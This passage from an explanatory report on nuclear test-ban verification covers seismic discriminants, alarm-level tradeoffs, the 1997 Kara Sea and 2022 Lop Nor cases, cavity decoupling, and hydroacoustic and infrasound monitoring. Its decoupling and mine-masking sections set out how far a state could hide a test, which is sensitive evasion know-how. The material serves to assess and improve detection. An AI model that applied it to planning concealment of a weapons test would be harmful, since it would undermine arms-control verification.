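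Two other methods use the direction of ground movement. An explosion pushes the ground up first at every station, while an earthquake pushes it up at some and pulls it down at others. A clear downward first movement therefore rules out an explosion. Seismologists can also model the whole recording to calculate a moment tensor, which describes the forces at the source and distinguishes fault slip from expansion or collapse. *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025) lists waveform modelling among the tools that Britain's nuclear-test monitors use, alongside depth, surface waves and the P/S ratio.

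| Discriminant | Approximate lower limit | Stations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Detection threshold | Usually three or more |
| Depth | No fixed limit, harder below mb 4.5 | One good array for an echo, otherwise several stations, including one nearby |
| Surface waves against body waves | mb 4 | One, preferably several |
| P/S ratio | Magnitude 3, lower at well-studied sites | One good regional station |
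| First movement | Depends on a clear first arrival | One, if the movement is downward |
| Moment tensor | 4.0 near Lop Nor, 3.3 in Nevada | Several in different directions |

### Mines

Probably a few hundred chemical explosions worldwide reach magnitude 3 each year, and very few reach magnitude 4. A single large charge fired deep underground could be mistaken for a small nuclear test.

Mines almost always fire many small charges one after another, because that breaks up more rock. High-frequency recordings can reveal the sequence. Open-pit blasts also make infrasound, which a well-contained nuclear test is not expected to do.

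Deep mines complicate screening even when no explosives are used, because stressed rock can fail suddenly in a rockburst. *Regional Signal Characteristics for Use in Screening Seismic Events in Rockburst Areas* examined more than 1,000 events near 35 places with a history of rockbursts. The standard screening rules at the IDC's prototype removed only five of these events.

### What automatic screening leaves undecided

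The IDC's own screening program also does worst with small events. Villagrán and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2024 it screened out about 45 percent of events between mb 3.5 and 4, while another 38 percent had too little data to screen. It screened out about 95 percent of events above mb 6.

The P/S ratio would help most where the program is weakest. The National Academy of Sciences reported that, in early trials, a cautious version of it screened out more than 60 percent of events of magnitude 3.5 or more. The IDC still does not use the ratio in its decisions. It has some reason for caution, because a proposed version of the rule screened out known mine blasts even though they are explosions.

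The rules are also hard to test, because modern stations have recorded few nuclear explosions. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (2000) tested them on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997, only two of which were nuclear tests. It added 93 older explosions from Nevada and Semipalatinsk.

### False suspicions and missed explosions

The prototype data centre listed about 50 events a day, or about 18,000 a year. If a screening method wrongly flagged one earthquake in 1,000, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year, or about 35 at 2024's total. Suppose that one secret nuclear test also took place each year, and the method had a 90 percent chance of flagging it. Even though the method would classify 99.9 percent of earthquakes correctly, only about one flagged event in 20 would be nuclear.

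That is far more than the one or two "problem events" a year that the National Academy of Sciences counted, and the National Research Council later put the figure below about one. Combining discriminants explains part of the difference. If a second, independent discriminant wrongly flags one earthquake in 20, the 18 suspicions fall to about one. But problem events are the events that somebody thought worth investigating, and an odd signal near a nuclear test site attracts far more attention than one in Fiji, so the count doesn't measure the error rate of any discriminant.

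Analysts can also reduce false suspicions by raising the alarm level, the value above which they treat an event as a possible explosion, but they will then miss more explosions. Suppose the P/S measurements for earthquakes and explosions form two bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart.

| Alarm level (standard deviations above the earthquake average) | False suspicions a year among 18,000 earthquakes | Explosions missed |
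| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 410 | 2% |
| 3.1 | About 18 | 18% |
| 4 | About 0.6 | 50% |

Reducing problem events to the National Research Council's rate with this one measurement would mean missing half of all explosions. A better discriminant reduces both problem events and missed explosions. If the centres were five standard deviations apart, the middle setting would miss only 3 percent of explosions.

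Researchers show the tradeoff between missed explosions and false alarms with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of explosions correctly identified against the share of earthquakes wrongly flagged at every possible alarm threshold. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (2024) used these curves to compare neural networks with P/S ratios.

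The choice of alarm level on the curve depends on whether a government is more worried about missing a test or about making a false accusation. The government can use a low level for deciding which events to study and a much higher one for accusing another state. In August 1997 the United States went from studying an event to accusing another state within days.

### The Kara Sea earthquake of 1997

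On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested until 1990. The CIA was already watching the test site, and its satellite photographs showed equipment going into holes in the ground and cables running from the holes to nearby buildings. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, quoted an analyst who called the activity "a dead ringer" for past test preparations.

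About an hour after the event, the prototype data centre's computers placed it in the Kara Sea, off the islands. But on 18 August a committee led by the CIA discarded the readings from Russia and Sweden because it considered the sensors badly calibrated. The remaining data still suggested a location at sea but no longer ruled out the test site. The alert sent to policymakers left out this uncertainty. It placed the event at the test site and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

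Washington summoned the Russian ambassador. On 21 August the director of NORSAR told the Pentagon that the event was offshore and at least 100 km from the site, but a week later the accusation reached the newspapers. Officials cited a depth of zero as evidence against an earthquake, but Sykes explained that analysts had set the depth to zero because they lacked the data to calculate it.

*Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) presents strong evidence that the event did not happen at the test site. At a station in northern Finland, the gap between the P-wave and the S-wave was eight seconds longer than for a nuclear test in 1990, so the event must have been farther from the station than the test site is. The sea at the event's location is about 400 metres deep, and the CIA found no sign of drilling or of an underwater blast.

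Identifying the event took longer. The best-placed array, in northern Norway, was under repair. NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) reported that its scientists found no surface waves and considered the P/S ratio inconclusive. Richards and Kim thought the ratio clearly indicated an earthquake, and *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* took the same view. NORSAR also found a magnitude 2.6 aftershock four hours later, too small for the data centre to list under its rules. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but stations would not be able to detect any after a small nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya.

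On 4 November the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) stated that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but that experts could not be sure whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The depth of the source provided the missing evidence. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, re-read the recordings from 23 stations and concluded that the source was at least 10 km down, and probably 20 to 30 km. To determine the depth, they needed both the P-wave and the S-wave from the nearest station, which was outside the IMS.

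The case came up again in the 1999 Senate debate on the treaty. There had been similar cases. Sykes counted five small earthquakes around Novaya Zemlya between 1986 and 1997, and American defence officials had at first called four of them suspicious or ambiguous. He warned that such claims might leave the United States without the credibility it would need if Russia ever did cheat.

### The Lop Nor earthquake of 2022

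On 27 February 2022 a seismic event of mb 4.8 occurred near China's test site at Lop Nor. A fully coupled explosion of that magnitude would have yielded about 3 kt. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) placed the event about 25 km northwest of the site's test tunnels by locating it jointly with past nuclear tests whose positions were well known.

Distance alone would not have ruled out a Chinese nuclear test, because China could have dug a new tunnel, but the source was too deep for a test. Gibbons and colleagues' model of the regional recordings put it 20 to 25 km down, and echoes recorded in Alaska were consistent with that depth. The moment tensor showed almost no change in volume, whereas an explosion would have produced a large expansion. The tensor matched a reverse fault, in which compression pushes one block of rock up over another, as in earlier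 earthquakes in the area. The recordings also looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests.

The size of the event made all this much easier. A magnitude 4.3 event near Lop Nor in March 2003 was hard to identify from distant recordings, and seismologists eventually used five methods to show that it was an earthquake. Kitov recounts the US allegation that China carried out a secret test there on 22 June 2020. The signals recorded that day were far weaker than those from either of these events.

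## How a cavity muffles an explosion, and how far that raises the threshold

A nuclear device set off in a large underground cavity produces much weaker seismic waves than one packed tightly in rock, an effect called decoupling. The United States raised the possibility in 1959, in test-ban talks with Britain and the Soviet Union, and doubters have cited it ever since as a reason nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. *Analyses of the Seismic Characteristics of U.S. and Russian Cavity Decoupled Explosions*, a 1990s paper by Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, still called decoupling "the greatest challenge to effective seismic monitoring" of a comprehensive ban.

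### Why the waves are weaker

An explosion packed in rock melts, crushes and permanently pushes aside the rock around it, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The National Academy of Sciences gave the example of a 1 kt explosion in a spherical, 25-metre-radius cavity about a kilometre down in salt. The pressure on the walls would be around 150 atmospheres, low enough for the salt to spring back instead of breaking or flowing. Seismologists call such an explosion fully decoupled, although it still produces seismic waves because the walls move.

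Beyond that size, enlarging the cavity does not muffle the explosion any further. The pressure of the gas is roughly

P = kE / V

where E is the energy released, V is the volume of the cavity and k depends on the gas. The strength of the low-frequency waves is proportional to P × V, which equals kE whatever the volume. Doubling the volume halves the pressure, but the gas then pushes on a larger wall.

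The decoupling factor measures how much the cavity muffles the explosion:

D = Y / Yₐ

Here Y is the actual yield and Yₐ is the apparent yield, the yield of a fully coupled explosion that would produce the same waves. If 700 tonnes in a cavity produces the same waves as 10 tonnes packed in rock, the decoupling factor is 70. For small explosions, a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85 units and a factor of 20 lowers it by 1.3. A network's threshold in tonnes rises by the same factor, so if it can just detect 90 tonnes packed in rock, it could miss an explosion of up to about 6.3 kt decoupled by a factor of 70.

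The muffling is weaker at high frequencies. According to calculations cited by the National Research Council, the muffling factor for a fully decoupled 10 kt explosion falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 hertz. For 1 kt, it falls to 30 at about 15 hertz and to 10 at about 25 hertz. Regional stations often record signals up to 20 hertz in most of Russia, in North Korea and near the Chinese and Indian test sites. They therefore have a better chance of detecting a muffled test than the low-frequency factor suggests.

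### The experiments in salt

The first trials used chemical explosives in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* describes pairs of explosions, one packed in the salt and the other in a cavity with a radius of 6 or 15 feet (1.8 or 4.6 metres). The charges ranged from 20 pounds to a few tons. The American physicist Albert Latter had predicted that a cavity would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 100, and the trials confirmed that cavities muffle explosions.

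The best evidence comes from two American nuclear explosions in the Tatum salt dome in Mississippi. The first, Salmon, had a yield of 5.3 kt and was packed in the salt. It left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In 1966, more than two years later, the United States set off Sterling, with a yield of 0.38 kt, inside that cavity. The plan was to compare Sterling's signals with Salmon's and with those from about two tons of chemical explosive in a nearby hole, according to USGS's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967).

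Sterling's decoupling factor was about 72, give or take 8, so its seismic waves were about as large as those from a coupled explosion of a little over 5 tonnes. A calculation made just before the test had predicted a factor of 125.

The original analysis also found that Sterling's signal weakened at frequencies above about 10 hertz, a quarter of the frequency that the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* traced this result to noise that had not been properly accounted for, and found that the experiment matched the theory almost perfectly. The correction favours monitors, because it means a decoupled explosion keeps more of the high frequencies that regional stations can record.

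The Soviet Union tried a much larger explosion at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. A 64 kt explosion in a salt dome there in 1971 left a cavity about 74 metres across, and in 1976 Soviet testers set off 8 to 10 kt inside it. The first explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the second 4.06. Both devices were at about the same depth, where magnitude rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in yield, so the second explosion looked 100 times smaller than the first, or about 640 tonnes. Its actual yield was roughly 12 to 15 times that, which is the factor by which the cavity muffled it.

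The Azgir cavity was big enough to fully decouple only about 3 kt. The explosion had three times that yield, so the gas pushed the salt too far for it to spring back, and much of the muffling was lost. Computer models adjusted to fit the Sterling test give a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times the factor recorded at distant stations.

The National Research Council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded the 1976 explosion well, as did others as far away as Canada. News reports at the time said that analysts had promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test. Kitov writes that the cavity hid the explosion from stations outside the Soviet Union, but the Council's account is more convincing because it gives a magnitude calculated from distant recordings.

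### Hard rock

Most countries have few suitable salt deposits, or none. There is no thick salt at the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites and no known salt anywhere in North Korea, so a state testing in any of these places would have to use another kind of rock. Nobody is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock. In the 1985 Mill Yard test, the United States set off a small nuclear device in a hemispherical cavity in soft rock in Nevada, but experts disagree about how much the cavity muffled the explosion.

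Chemical explosions provide most of the evidence. In *Seismic characteristics of cavity decoupled explosions in limestone*, Murphy, Kitov and colleagues (1997) analysed a 1960 Soviet series from a mine in what is now Kyrgyzstan. Soviet scientists set off 10 charges packed in limestone and 12 in cavities, using 0.1, 1 or 6 tonnes of explosive, and recorded the waves 10 to 250 metres away. Muffling a given charge took about as large a cavity in limestone as it does in salt. At low frequencies, cavities 6 to 12 times as long as they were wide muffled the waves about as well as spherical ones. Kitov has since given a lower muffling factor, around 5 to 10, for tunnel-like cavities.

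The National Research Council adopted a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock, based on chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons. That range is uncertain for nuclear tests because a nuclear device releases its energy from a much smaller mass than chemical explosives, so the blast acts differently on the cavity walls, and because a one-kiloton test would be 100 times as large as the largest of these charges. The Council thought a state determined not to be caught would assume a factor no higher than 10 to 20 and stay below 500 tonnes.

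### How the cavity grows with the yield

The cavity's volume must increase in proportion to the yield to keep the pressure on the walls the same. The sphere for 1 kt, with a radius of 25 metres, has a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres, or about 26 Olympic swimming pools. A 10 kt explosion would need the volume of 260 pools in a single open space more than 100 metres across. A larger cavity is also more likely to collapse before the test, and it has to be deep enough for the rock above to contain the gas.

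According to the National Research Council, the difficulties grow above about 1 kt. Building a spherical cavity for that yield in hard rock would be expensive and require skills that few countries have. The largest existing caverns are often too shallow. The ice rink that Norway excavated in hard rock for the 1994 Winter Olympics spans 61 metres, but its roof is only 25 to 50 metres below the surface, which is far too shallow to contain a sizeable nuclear explosion.

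Both Sterling and Azgir avoided the excavation problem by reusing the cavity from an earlier nuclear explosion. That earlier explosion has to be 14 to 20 times as large as the one it will later hide, so monitors would easily detect it. Eight cavities from Soviet explosions in salt could each fully decouple at least 1 kt, and the largest could decouple 4.2 kt. All eight are in what is now Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. The cavities in Russia could fully decouple 0.5 to 0.9 kt at most. The locations of all these cavities are known, and earthquakes are so rare in these areas that any tremor would attract attention.

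Industry makes much larger cavities in salt by pumping in fresh water and pumping out brine. These cavities are the strongest basis for claims that a state could hide an explosion of several kilotons, but nobody is known to have tested a nuclear device in one. Operators rarely drain very large ones, because the walls may then collapse. An explosion in a cavity full of brine would not be decoupled at all.

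### Other risks for the evader

Muffling the seismic waves does not reduce the radioactive gas. In an ordinary underground test, molten rock and the compression around the explosion help seal cracks. In a decoupled test, high-pressure gas pushes against thousands of square metres of cavity wall, and in hard rock some cracks in that wall will stay open. The National Academy of Sciences warned that a decoupled test of 1 to 5 kt could release debris in proportion to its full nuclear yield. Even after the small Mill Yard test, clearing the tunnel released 5.9 curies of radioactivity into the air.

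Excavation is hard to hide as well. Mining a cavity leaves a heap of broken rock. Dissolving one in salt requires pumps, tanks and about seven cubic metres of fresh water for each cubic metre of salt removed, or more than 450,000 cubic metres of water for the 1 kt cavity. Radar satellites may also detect the ground sinking above the cavity. The work would involve many people, any of whom might reveal it.

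The evader also cannot be sure of the yield, since tests are usually done to find out how a device performs. Suppose a state builds a salt cavity for 1 kt and expects a factor of 70. The explosion should look like 14 tonnes, with a magnitude of about 2.6. If the device instead yields 3 kt and the factor drops to 15, as at Azgir, the explosion will look like 200 tonnes, with a magnitude of about 3.75. A threefold error in yield would make the apparent explosion 14 times larger. In much of Asia, the network would go from almost certainly missing the test to almost certainly detecting it.

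### The evader's threshold

An evader would have to stay well below the threshold monitors usually quote, which is the yield they have a 90 percent chance of detecting. The National Research Council assumed that an evader would accept at most a 10 percent chance of detection, which for coupled explosions means cutting the yield to about a third of that threshold. Its table for 2010 networks combines this reduction with the decoupling factors.

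| Stations and region | Chance of detection | Magnitude | Packed in rock | Cavity in salt (factor 70) | Cavity in hard rock (factor 20–40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regional networks, including stations outside the IMS | 10% | 2.2 | 6 tonnes | 0.4 kt | 0.1–0.2 kt |
| The same | 90% | 2.8 | 20 tonnes | 1.6 kt | 0.4–0.9 kt |
| IMS, for Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America | 10% | 3.0 | 40 tonnes | 2.5 kt | 0.7–1.4 kt |
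| The same | 90% | 3.4 | 90 tonnes | 6.2 kt | 1.7–3.6 kt |
| IMS, for other regions | 10% | 3.4 | 90 tonnes | 6.2 kt | 1.8–3.6 kt |
| The same | 90% | 3.8 | 200 tonnes | 16 kt | 4–9 kt |

These yields are for rock that transmits seismic waves well, and they would be about two and a half times as large in rock that absorbs more of the signal. The Council cautioned against treating the table as a guide to what is practical, because no experiment has shown that a factor of 70 is achievable at a kiloton or more.

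A series of tests is riskier still. A state with a 90 percent chance of hiding one test has only a 73 percent chance of hiding three, if the chances are independent. Better analysis could also expose a hidden test later, because the recordings remain in archives. Archived recordings eventually revealed the small Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk.

### The largest test a state could hope to hide

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a state could not reliably hide a decoupled test larger than 1 or 2 kt. Multiplying a detection threshold of 100 tonnes by a decoupling factor of 70 gives 7 kt, but the Academy considered hiding a test that large implausible because the evader would have to overcome every obstacle at once. The evader would also have to escape detection by national intelligence and thousands of other seismometers, as well as the IMS.

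The National Research Council's 2012 estimate was somewhat lower. The council found that in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America, an evader would have to stay below 1 kt, even with full decoupling, to keep the risk of detection to 10 percent. It considered evasion credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and only up to a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored places. At Novaya Zemlya, for example, an evader could set off only 2 to 5 tonnes without a cavity, or at most 200 tonnes in a hard-rock cavity.

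The limit of 1 kt depends on regional stations, some outside the IMS. With the IMS alone, the limit in the table is 2.5 kt in salt. The Council discounted that figure partly because suitable salt domes are scarce and partly because it expected intelligence agencies to notice the work, an expectation that seismologists cannot test.

Sceptics set the limit higher. Turnbull and Leith argued that a state could use large mined cavities to decouple explosions much larger than a kiloton. They pointed to the enormous caverns that industry has already created in salt, and to elongated cavities in hard rock, which are easier to build than spheres. The Soviet limestone experiments give some support to the argument about elongated cavities. In 1991, researchers led by Stevens calculated that muffling would remain strong even when the explosion was too large for its cavity, but Azgir is evidence against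 that.

Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had already conducted evasive nuclear tests in mines, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. But 47 stations recorded the 1972 explosion, and its magnitude of 4.6 was about what a coupled explosion of the announced 2.1 kt would produce. The 1979 explosion, 300 tonnes in a coal mine, had a magnitude of 3.3, and the National Research Council attributed its weak signal to soft rock.

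Some have claimed that a cavity could hide explosions of 20 or even 50 kt. Even if the cavity muffled them by a factor of 70, they would look like coupled explosions of about 290 and 710 tonnes, far above the Academy's projected threshold for most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa. The same factor would raise the CTBTO's present worldwide figure of 500 tonnes to 35 kt, but an explosion that large would need a cavity of more than two million cubic metres. According to the Council, experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt.

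The disagreement is therefore about yields of roughly 1 to 10 kt. The result of the only experiment in that range, at Azgir, was unfavorable to an evader, but the cavity was too small to decouple the explosion fully. Nobody has tested a fully decoupled explosion of several kilotons, so the argument that a country could not carry one out undetected rests mainly on the difficulty of preparing it in secret.

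### Hiding a test among mine blasts

A state could also try to disguise a nuclear test as part of a large mine blast. Mines fire their charges in sequence, so each small charge adds little to the signal, and a single nuclear explosion would stand out unless it were very small. A 1993 study by the seismologist Smith found that the hidden explosion could be no more than about 10 percent of the total. For the largest routine mine blasts, that limit is 20 to 60 tonnes.

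To hide a one-kiloton test among mine blasts, a state would also need a decoupling cavity, which it could dig under cover of the mining. But a mine that often produces large blasts also gives seismologists many recordings for comparison, and the Council judged masking less credible in 2012 than it had seemed in 2002. Identifying the source of a suspicious signal may be harder than detecting it. If a state said the source was a single large chemical explosion, others would struggle to check, because the treaty makes reporting such explosions voluntary.

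### The American experiment of September 2026

The National Research Council recommended in 2012 that the United States use modern computing and new experiments to study decoupling in different kinds of rock. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada National Security Site. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant especially to improve detection of decoupled explosions. It linked the work to the US government's claim that China had conducted a decoupled test in 2020. China has called the allegation "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*).

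Researchers measured ground motion, infrasound and electromagnetic signals. They also placed radioactive tracers with the explosives and took samples, which could show how gas escapes through the rock. NNSA plans to use the data to check its models and refine its detection algorithms. It called the experiment a success but did not announce the size of the charge, the decoupling factor or any other result, so the published estimates of what a state could hide have not changed. Even a precise decoupling factor from this experiment would not show how a one-kiloton nuclear explosion behaves in hard rock.

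## Hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide detection

Seismic stations work best for underground explosions. They cover the southern oceans poorly, an explosion high in the air shakes the ground only weakly, and no seismic recording can show that an explosion was nuclear. The IMS therefore also has hydroacoustic stations to detect sound in the sea, infrasound stations to detect sound in the air, and radionuclide stations to detect radioactive material. The last known atmospheric test was in 1980, and every known test since has been underground, so the hydroacoustic and infrasound networks have never had a nuclear explosion in the sea or the air to record.

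### The deep sound channel

Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 km per second, more slowly in cold water and faster under pressure. The water gets colder with depth, which slows sound down until a depth of roughly a kilometre, where the rising pressure outweighs the cooling and sound speeds up again. Oceanographers call the layer where sound is slowest the SOFAR (Sound Fixing and Ranging) channel.

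The channel traps sound because waves bend towards slower water. The rule is Snell's law:

sin θ / c = constant

where θ is the angle between the wave's path and the vertical, and c is the speed of sound. A wave that climbs or dives out of the channel enters faster water, so θ must grow and the path tilts towards the horizontal. When θ reaches 90 degrees, the wave turns back. If the speed is 1,480 metres per second in the channel and reaches 1,500 above and below it, every wave that sets out within about 9 degrees of the horizontal stays trapped.

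Sound trapped in the ocean's sound channel spreads only horizontally and avoids the surface and seabed, where it would lose energy. Between 10 and 10,000 km from the source, spreading reduces its intensity by a factor of about 1,000, compared with a factor of a million for sound that spreads in every direction. This is why 11 stations are enough for the large oceans. According to CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic monitoring*, the layout gives most weight to the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly water. Land blocks the sound, and the channel disappears at high latitudes, where the surface water is already cold.

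### Hydrophones and island seismometers

Six of the 11 hydroacoustic stations use hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. Floats hold them in the ocean's sound channel, at depths of about 550 to 1,200 metres, and a cable carries their signals to shore. Each group of three forms a triangle with sides of about 2 km. Sound takes up to 1.3 seconds to cross it, and the differences in arrival time show which direction the sound came from. Five of these six stations have a triangle on each side of an island, because the island blocks sound from the far side. The sixth, off Cape Leeuwin in Australia, has a single triangle about 100 km from the coast.

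The other five stations use seismometers on land, on islands with steep underwater slopes. Sound from the ocean strikes the land and turns into a seismic wave called a T-phase (T for tertiary, because it arrives after the P-wave and S-wave). The conversion loses energy, and *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022) adds that recognizing a T-phase with certainty can take considerable work and skill.

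The network's mix of hydrophones and seismometers was a compromise over cost. *The CTBT Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years* (Lawrence, Haralabus and colleagues) says that negotiators in the 1990s first considered 20 cabled stations, then 11, and finally replaced five of the 11 with seismometers. They also left out the Arctic Ocean. The seismometer stations are much noisier than the hydrophones, and the IDC does not use T-phases to locate events, so the number of stations useful for locating an explosion in the water is closer to six than 11.

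### How small an explosion the hydrophones can detect

The National Research Council put the detection threshold for underwater explosions at 10 tonnes or less worldwide and below 1 tonne in most of the oceans. In the open ocean it is often under 100 kg. The threshold is higher in enclosed seas such as the Mediterranean because the IMS depends on seismic stations there. Even 10 tonnes is a fiftieth of the CTBTO's worldwide figure of 500 tonnes.

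Experiments support these low figures. In *Long-Range Detection and Location of Shallow Underwater Explosions Using Deep-Sound-Channel Hydrophones*, Prior, Meless and colleagues (2011) used explosions of known time and place, each equivalent to less than 40 kg of TNT. Hydrophones recorded them up to 16,000 km away. The measured directions were within half a degree of the true ones, or about 50 km at a distance of 6,000 km. Arrival times differed from the predictions by around 10 seconds, or 15 km of travel.

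*Analysis of Nuclear Explosion Detection Capability of IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) models a detection threshold below 1 kg close to a station. However, distance is a poor guide to what a station will record. *Underwater explosions recorded at IMS hydroacoustic stations from well-defined experiments* (Oliveira, Prior and colleagues, 2024) examined charges of 0.8 to 18,000 kg in the Atlantic and found that both kinds of station recorded the large ones well. With small charges, a distant explosion in shallow water on the continental shelf was sometimes easier to detect than a closer one in deep water, because sound from the shelf reflects off its edge into the sound channel, while sound from deep water may never enter it.

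Background noise is rising too. In the northeast Pacific, shipping raised the noise between 30 and 50 hertz by 10 to 12 decibels in about 40 years. A signal in that band now needs three to four times the amplitude to stand out as clearly as before.

### Recognizing an underwater explosion

Most earthquake signals in the ocean have little energy above 30 hertz, while an explosion in the water produces strong sound from 1 to 100 hertz. An explosion at some depth also leaves a more distinctive mark. Its hot gas forms a bubble that expands, collapses under the water's pressure and expands again, sending out a fresh pulse each time. For chemical charges, the interval before the first repeat is roughly

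T = 2.11 W^(1/3) / (d + 10)^(5/6)

where T is in seconds, W is the charge in kilograms of TNT and d is its depth in metres. A 100 kg charge at 30 metres gives about 0.45 seconds. If the formula held for much larger explosions, 1 kt at 500 metres would give about 1.2 seconds. The IDC's software searches signals for this kind of repetition. It will not find any if the explosion is so shallow that the bubble bursts through the surface, and some volcanic and ice noises also have the high frequencies of an explosion.

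Analysts also cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one by its sound. This matters less in the ocean than on land, because large chemical explosions are very rare at sea. The IMS locates only a handful of events a year from hydroacoustic signals alone, so governments could study every suspicious one closely. A nuclear explosion in the water would also release large amounts of radioactive material.

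The loss of the Argentine submarine ARA San Juan on 15 November 2017 showed how far away the hydrophones can detect a sound and how hard their recordings are to interpret. The IDC's automatic system listed no event, because its designers had tuned it for nuclear explosions and for few false alarms. Five days later, staff began searching the recordings. They found a short, sharp signal at Ascension Island, about 6,000 km from the submarine's last reported position, and a matching one at the Crozet Islands, about 7,700 km away. The bearings of the two signals crossed near that position.

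With only the two hydrophone stations, the area of uncertainty was about 34,000 square kilometres. Adding a faint P-wave from the same event, recorded by an Argentine seismic station outside the IMS, reduced it to about 750 square kilometres. To check the method, the Argentine Navy dropped a depth charge equivalent to about 100 kg of TNT. Both hydrophone stations recorded it, and the calculated position was 39 km from the drop point. A year later searchers found the wreck less than 20 km from where the CTBTO had placed the signal.

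The cause of the signal remained uncertain. The depth charge's signal showed a bubble pulse after about 0.45 seconds at both stations. The submarine's signal had an echo after about a third of a second, but the delay differed slightly between the two stations. A bubble should give the same delay everywhere, so the echo did not support an explosion as the cause.

### The repair at Diego Garcia

The hydroacoustic network's main weakness is its reliance on a few long cables that are hard to reach. In March 2014 a cable broke 189 km off Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, and cut off the northern half of station HA08. That half was still sending no data in June 2017, when the last of the 11 stations was certified and the CTBTO declared the network complete.

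HA08 North was not repaired until 2026. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes how a ship hooked the two ends of the cable from the seabed, almost 2 km down, and spliced new cable between them. Before splicing, the crew tested the hydrophones, which still worked after 12 years without power. Data reached Vienna again on 17 June 2026. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were then fully operational for the first time, which no other part of the IMS has achieved.

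The underwater equipment at the hydroacoustic stations has a design life of 20 years without maintenance, and station HA08 dates from 2000. In 2010 a tsunami destroyed the station off Chile, and its replacement was not in place until 2014. Lawrence and colleagues expect more breakdowns at unpredictable times, and expect repairs to cost much more than at any other type of IMS station. Engineers have been developing modular hydrophones so that a remotely operated vehicle could replace a faulty part on the seabed.

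### Infrasound and the winds

An explosion in the atmosphere produces sound at many frequencies. Air quickly absorbs the high frequencies, but infrasound, which is sound below the roughly 20 hertz where human hearing begins, travels much farther and can circle the Earth in about 40 hours. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) describes each IMS infrasound station as a group of 4 to 15 microbarometers, often spread over several square kilometres. These instruments measure tiny changes in air pressure at frequencies between 0.02 and 4 hertz. As with a seismic array, the order in which a wave reaches the instruments shows which direction it came from.

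Wind causes much of the noise at infrasound stations because gusts also change the air pressure. Stations reduce this noise by connecting each instrument to many air inlets spaced apart. At 1 hertz a sound wave is about 340 metres long, so it reaches all the inlets almost together and its pressure adds up. Gusts are smaller, so their effects differ between inlets and partly cancel.

High-altitude wind has a larger effect, because it decides where the sound comes back to the ground. The speed that matters for a wave's path is approximately

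c = 20.05 √K + w

in metres per second, where K is the air temperature in kelvins and w is the wind blowing in the wave's direction. At the ground, at 15°C and with no wind, c is 340. Around 50 km up, the air is near −3°C and c is 330 in still air. Since the wave has not reached faster air than it left, it keeps climbing. With a tailwind of 50 metres per second at that height, c becomes 380, and the wave bends back down. It may then bounce off the ground and repeat the journey many times. This is the same trapping as in the ocean's sound channel, except that the duct works in only some directions. Against the same wind, c is 280 and the sound escapes upwards. Some of it returns from above about 100 km, where the air is hot, but the thin air there absorbs much of it.

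Winds about 50 km up blow mainly east in winter and west in summer, and they weaken and reverse in between. A station that would easily record a given explosion in January may therefore miss it in July. Models cited by the National Research Council predict the best detection around January and July, when the winds are strong and steady. Explosions are easiest to locate in spring and autumn, because the sound then reaches stations in more directions. A single yearly threshold for infrasound does not show these differences.

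The Council reported that the 42 stations working at the time could detect an atmospheric explosion of 1 kt across 80 percent of the Earth's surface. The full network of 60 should cover 90 to 95 percent. The threshold falls to tens of tonnes where stations are close enough and the winds are favourable, chiefly in the Northern Hemisphere. These figures depend heavily on models of the upper atmosphere, which researchers had checked against only a few explosions of known size and location.

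On 15 February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, with an energy of several hundred kilotons, the largest event the infrasound network had recorded. At the nearest stations the direction of the sound kept changing, so CTBTO scientists could tell early on that the source was probably a meteor crossing the sky. A station in Alaska recorded the sound three times as it circled the planet. The event confirmed that infrasound travels far and that arrays can follow its source, but an explosion hundreds of times larger than 1 kt is little evidence of whether the network would detect 1 kt on a windy day.

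Infrasound stations also record volcanoes, aircraft, rockets and aurorae. The IDC has at times had to switch off its automatic infrasound processing because it produced too many false alarms. The processing used methods that came from seismology and took too little account of the atmosphere's movement. By 2012 researchers had developed methods designed for infrasound, and the Council considered them promising.

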